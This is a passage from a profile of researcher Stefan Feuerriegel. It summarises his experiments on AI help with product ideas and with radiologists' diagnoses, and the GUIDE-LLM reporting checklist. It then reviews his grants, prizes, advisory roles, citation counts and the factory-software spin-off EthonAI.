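| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Only rewriting and questions significantly improved quality compared with no AI. Rewriting produced the best ideas with the least effort, but the ideas were more alike. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of participants simply accepted the AI's version. Questions kept the ideas varied and made people feel the result was more their own, but took more effort.

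In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students. Questions and rewriting again improved quality, by almost the same amount. The researchers added a version in which the AI led over several steps, and its ideas were not significantly less diverse than those from the question condition. Some of the sameness in the first experiment may therefore come from letting the AI rewrite everything at once rather than from letting it lead. The advantage in ownership held up better. Participants felt more ownership with questions than in every other AI condition except suggestions, which the researchers did not directly compare with questions.

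*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

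Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning had a diagnostic accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Neither of the last two groups did significantly better than the radiologists without AI.

The list seems to have made doctors too trusting. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they still adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for the step-by-step version. A list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. But doctors who saw a single diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning, so the evidence that reasoning helps doctors catch errors comes mainly from the comparison with the list.

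Part of the gain also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The format still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for this. The effect was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all were wrong, though this left out many cases where the advice could make a difference. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. With more accurate models, doctors may gain less from learning when to overrule the advice and more from learning when to follow it.

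### Documenting research with language models

In these experiments, small technical choices changed the results. One added instruction cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, and replacing Grok 4 with GPT-5.2 changed the effect from an increase in belief to a decrease. Researchers do not always control such changes, as when Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data. If researchers report only that they "used an LLM", nobody can properly repeat the study or work out why a second one produced different results.

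In mid-2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural and social scientists, in the *Nature Human Behaviour* article *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. The article has more than 70 authors, including Barbara Plank, who works on AI and computational linguistics at LMU Munich. According to LMU's *Latest Updates* (2026), the checklist covers models, prompts, settings, validation procedures and reproducible workflows.

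Researchers first explain what they used the model for, such as writing survey questions, judging answers or talking to participants. They then state how much a human supervised it and whether anyone checked its output before participants saw it. Other items cover the exact model version, any personal data the model processed, and any links to the companies that develop such models. A study that uses several models for different purposes needs separate answers for each.

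*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) tested AI-written explanations of charts on people. Its checklist gives the date of the GPT-4o version used in a first study with 63 participants and names the newer model used in the main study with 128. It also records that two of the researchers compared the AI's explanations with expert-written ones before participants saw them. With these details, readers can judge whether the results might apply to another model.

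The checklist makes studies easier to evaluate, but researchers still cannot repeat a study if a company withdraws the model it used. The checklist also does not show whether a model was trained on the test questions, which Spitzer and colleagues had to check because their cases were public. Feuerriegel's LLM SoccerArena project avoids this problem by having models such as GPT, Claude and Mistral predict matches at the 2026 football World Cup before they are played.

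## Grants, honors, advisory roles and spin-offs

Feuerriegel appeared on *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news programme, in June 2026 because of LLM SoccerArena, according to MCML. Media appearances, grants, prizes, advisory posts, and publication and citation counts are evidence of different things, though biographies often group them together. A grant shows that reviewers thought a plan was worth funding, and a prize shows that a jury admired finished work. An advisory post shows that an organisation wanted his knowledge. Publication and citation counts measure how much he and his co-authors have written and how often others cite it.

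### Grants

Feuerriegel's best-documented grant dates from his time in Zurich, when the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public funder of research, gave him an Eccellenza Grant for a project called "Data-driven health management". *Eccellenza* (2021), the SNSF's list of all recipients of the award, places him in the 2019 round. Of the 45 recipients that year, Feuerriegel and 10 others received grants. The other 34 received Eccellenza Professorial Fellowships, which paid the salaries of researchers who did not yet have a professorship.

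The grants were for people who had just become tenure-track assistant professors at a Swiss university. Applicants had to have started the job no more than 18 months before the application deadline (SNSF, 2017), so Feuerriegel, who started in October 2017, had until about April 2019 to apply. Rejected applicants could not reapply. SNSF shortlisted the best proposals, then sent them to outside reviewers and interviewed the candidates.

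A grant was worth up to CHF 1.5 million over five years. The money could pay for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, equipment, data, computing time, conferences and a fifth of the professor's salary.

SNSF's list does not include amounts or dates. If Feuerriegel applied under the call published in November 2018 (SNSF, 2018), his project could hardly have started before October 2019, because the rules required at least eleven months between the deadline and the start. He left for Munich in August 2021. Eccellenza projects lasted at least three years, so he probably moved partway through, and the CHF 1.5 million maximum is a poor guide to what he spent.

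LMU Munich School of Management calls the Eccellenza Grant Switzerland's equivalent of a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. The comparison is fair for the money and the career stage. An ERC Starting Grant normally pays up to €1.5 million over five years to researchers a few years past their doctorate, and its selection process also uses outside reviewers and an interview. But ERC applicants compete with researchers from all over Europe, while the Eccellenza Grant was open only to new assistant professors in Switzerland. The grant also did not replace ERC funding, since researchers in Switzerland could apply to the ERC at the time, and SNSF's rules mention that an Eccellenza fellow might also win ERC money.

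Feuerriegel's second large grant came in Munich in November 2024, when the German research ministry awarded almost €2 million to CausalNet, a three-year project on causal machine learning with him as its spokesperson. According to LMU Munich's *New collaborative projects* (2024), his partners are at Helmholtz AI, the Technical University of Munich, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the company Economic AI GmbH. The team wants to make causal methods work on data with very many variables, support their reliability with mathematical results, and publish the software as open source.

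LMU Munich School of Management reports that Feuerriegel's grants total more than €5.5 million, but some of this money may not have gone to his own group. For example, if the school counts all of CausalNet's funding, the total includes money that his partners spend.

The school also names Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Amazon among the companies that support the group. It does not say how much support they give or whether it is cash, computing time or something else. The support matters for his studies of language models because several of these companies develop such models. Researchers who use the reporting checklist he helped write are expected to declare such links.

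### Prizes

In January 2016, Feuerriegel, Pröllochs and Neumann won a Best Paper Award at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS), one of the main information systems conferences, for "Detecting Negation Scopes for Financial News Sentiment Using Reinforcement Learning". The University of Freiburg lists the award on its *Prizes and Awards* page, and it is the only research prize to Feuerriegel that a university confirms.

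The paper addresses a weakness of simple sentiment analysis. A program that counts words will treat "the company does not expect a loss" as bad news because it contains "loss". To avoid this mistake, the program has to work out which nearby words "not" negates. The three researchers used reinforcement learning for this, as Feuerriegel did for trading.

The award may have been for the best paper in one track rather than the whole conference. HICSS divides its papers into tracks, and other members of the Freiburg chair who won a year earlier had competed against the nominees in a single track.

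LMU Munich School of Management's *Prizes & Awards* page does not list Feuerriegel. The page includes only selected awards, and its newest entry is from May 2023, so his absence is weak evidence that he has won nothing since then.

Dominik Bär, a member of Feuerriegel's group, became "AI Newcomer of the Year" in 2023 for his work on protecting people from fake news on social media, according to LMU Munich School of Management's *News Overview*. The German research ministry and the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, give this award. It reflects well on Feuerriegel as Bär's supervisor, but it is not one of Feuerriegel's own honors.

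### Advisory roles and memberships

According to LMU Munich School of Management, Feuerriegel has been a member of a COVID-19 working group at the World Health Organization and has organised workshops with the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also advised the OECD's SDG Financing Lab, which works on financing the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

The clearest result of these roles is the study on dividing up HIV aid, which grew out of a collaboration with the OECD. The school does not say what he contributed at the WHO or what the Red Cross workshops covered. These roles show that the organisations were interested in his expertise, but it is hard to tell whether his advice changed any decisions.

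He has also contributed to the World Economic Forum's online articles, including one from 2023 arguing that explainable AI is changing manufacturing jobs for the better. Its subject is close to that of his factory experiment. He is a methodological expert for the *Academy of Management Journal*, a leading journal in its field. Such experts usually help editors judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions.

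Feuerriegel led the Ladenburg Roundtable on AI in companies, a meeting of researchers, as its scientific director. The Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Management decisions with artificial intelligence* summarises the discussion. The participants agreed that AI systems should be explainable, and complained that even experts often cannot tell why current systems decide as they do. They discussed experiments in which people and AI worked together effectively as long as the algorithm's decisions could be justified and its errors corrected. In Feuerriegel's later work with radiologists, however, those who saw heatmaps corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

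The participants also planned a standard curriculum for AI training in companies. They wanted to survey companies about the skills employees needed, then write the learning units. A conference on AI and management was to follow in Munich in early 2024.

Feuerriegel belongs to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, and to its Munich unit. He is also a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning and a fellow of the Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in AI, a German programme for training young researchers.

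Such memberships can help his students. In 2025 the Munich center paid for Abdurahman Maarouf, a member of his group, to spend three months at Princeton University with the computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro. Maarouf and Ribeiro both helped write the language model checklist the following year.

### Publications and citations

In August 2026, LMU Munich School of Management credited Feuerriegel with more than 70 journal articles, more than 80 peer-reviewed conference papers and more than 15,000 citations on Google Scholar.

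MCML's *Research Group Stefan Feuerriegel* has a similar total, 151 numbered entries, but this includes preprints (papers posted before peer review). At least two preprints appear twice, with Feuerriegel as last author in one entry and first author in the other.

Author order matters because it is often the only public clue to who did what. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Feuerriegel is last on about two-thirds of the 52 newest entries, all from 2026. A paper a week is too many for one person to write alone, so the list is best read as the output of a large group and its partners.

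Citation counts hide this division of labour. Google Scholar adds each citation of a paper to the total of every author, however many there are. The language model checklist has 81 authors. If it collects 810 citations, each author's total will rise by 810, whereas sharing the credit equally would give each of them 10. With equal sharing, a researcher's total would be

Σ cᵢ / nᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of citations of paper i and nᵢ the number of its authors. This has its own problem, since it gives the people who led a paper no more credit than someone who commented on a draft. Feuerriegel is the first author of the checklist and presumably did more than one eighty-first of the work.

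Citation counts also depend on the type of article. "Generative AI", an overview he and his co-authors published in *Business & Information Systems Engineering* in 2023, can attract citations from anyone who needs a definition. A new method for hidden confounding has a much smaller audience, even if it was harder to develop. The 15,000 citations are good evidence that researchers use work with Feuerriegel's name on it, but little evidence of how much he contributed to that work.

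### Spin-offs

LMU Munich School of Management says that Feuerriegel's research led to three spin-offs: TonalityTech, BLP Digital and EthonAI. It names the first two without describing them. German researchers often call the sentiment of a text its "tonality", so TonalityTech may stem from his work on company news. On its news page, the school also describes a fourth company, nextesy, as a spin-off of the group. Its founder is Milan Kuzmanovic, who worked on the HIV study.

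EthonAI, founded in 2021, makes software that helps factories detect defects and trace their causes. The chocolate maker Lindt & Sprüngli, for example, uses it to work out how temperature, humidity and raw materials affect the quality of its truffles.

Business reports differ on who founded EthonAI. Startupticker, a Swiss news site for start-ups, names Julian Senoner, Bernhard Kratzwald and the ETH professor Torbjørn Netland. Coulter's Reuters report, *Index Ventures backs AI manufacturing startup EthonAI in $16 million funding round*, names only Senoner and Netland. Katharina Wilhelm, who led the investment for the venture capital firm Index Ventures and so had reason to know, calls Senoner and Kratzwald the co-founders in *EthonAI raises $16.5m Series A*. She adds that they decided together with Netland to offer their technology to industry. None of the three reports mentions Feuerriegel.

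LMU can still be right to call EthonAI a spin-off from his research, because a university spin-off is a company that uses research results, and not everyone behind those results has to join it. Feuerriegel worked at ETH Zurich until 2021 and wrote the heatmap study with all three men. The study's factory experiment took place at the Siemens plant in Zug, which now uses EthonAI's software for quality control. According to Siemens' *When machines understand their own mistakes*, the software includes colour-coded heatmaps that explain its decisions.

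LMU gives Feuerriegel a large share of the credit for EthonAI, announcing the company's 2023 funding as a success for "an industrial tech spin-off from Prof. Feuerriegel's research". Tech.eu's *EthonAI secures $6.8 million seed funding* calls it "an industrial tech spin-off from ETH Zurich", which also covers the contributions of Senoner, Kratzwald and Netland. Wilhelm writes that EthonAI's own employees developed its core technology, so the university research may have been more of a starting point than a finished product.

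Three of the heatmap study's authors founded a company that sells software with heatmaps, which makes it more important for independent teams to repeat the experiment.

Wingman Ventures was among EthonAI's first investors and led an early round. The company then raised $6.8 million in 2023 in a round led by Earlybird Venture Capital and La Famiglia. In May 2024 it raised another CHF 15 million ($16.5 million) from Index Ventures, General Catalyst, Earlybird and Founderful.

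The investments show confidence in the business, but are not evidence that the software works as well as advertised. Tech.eu reported that manufacturers had cut quality losses by more than 50%, and Siemens, which offers EthonAI's software on its online marketplace, cites up to 80% less scrap. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison like the one in the heatmap study.

Siemens has kept expanding its use of the software, which now runs in eight of its factories and is being tested in 20 more. Siemens also gave Senoner and Kratzwald an "Inventor of the Year Award 2025" for open innovation. By then EthonAI had around 50 employees and an office in New York. SPREAD, the co-host of an industrial AI summit in October 2026, called the company Ethon in the summit programme and listed Senoner, previously the sole chief executive, as co-CEO.
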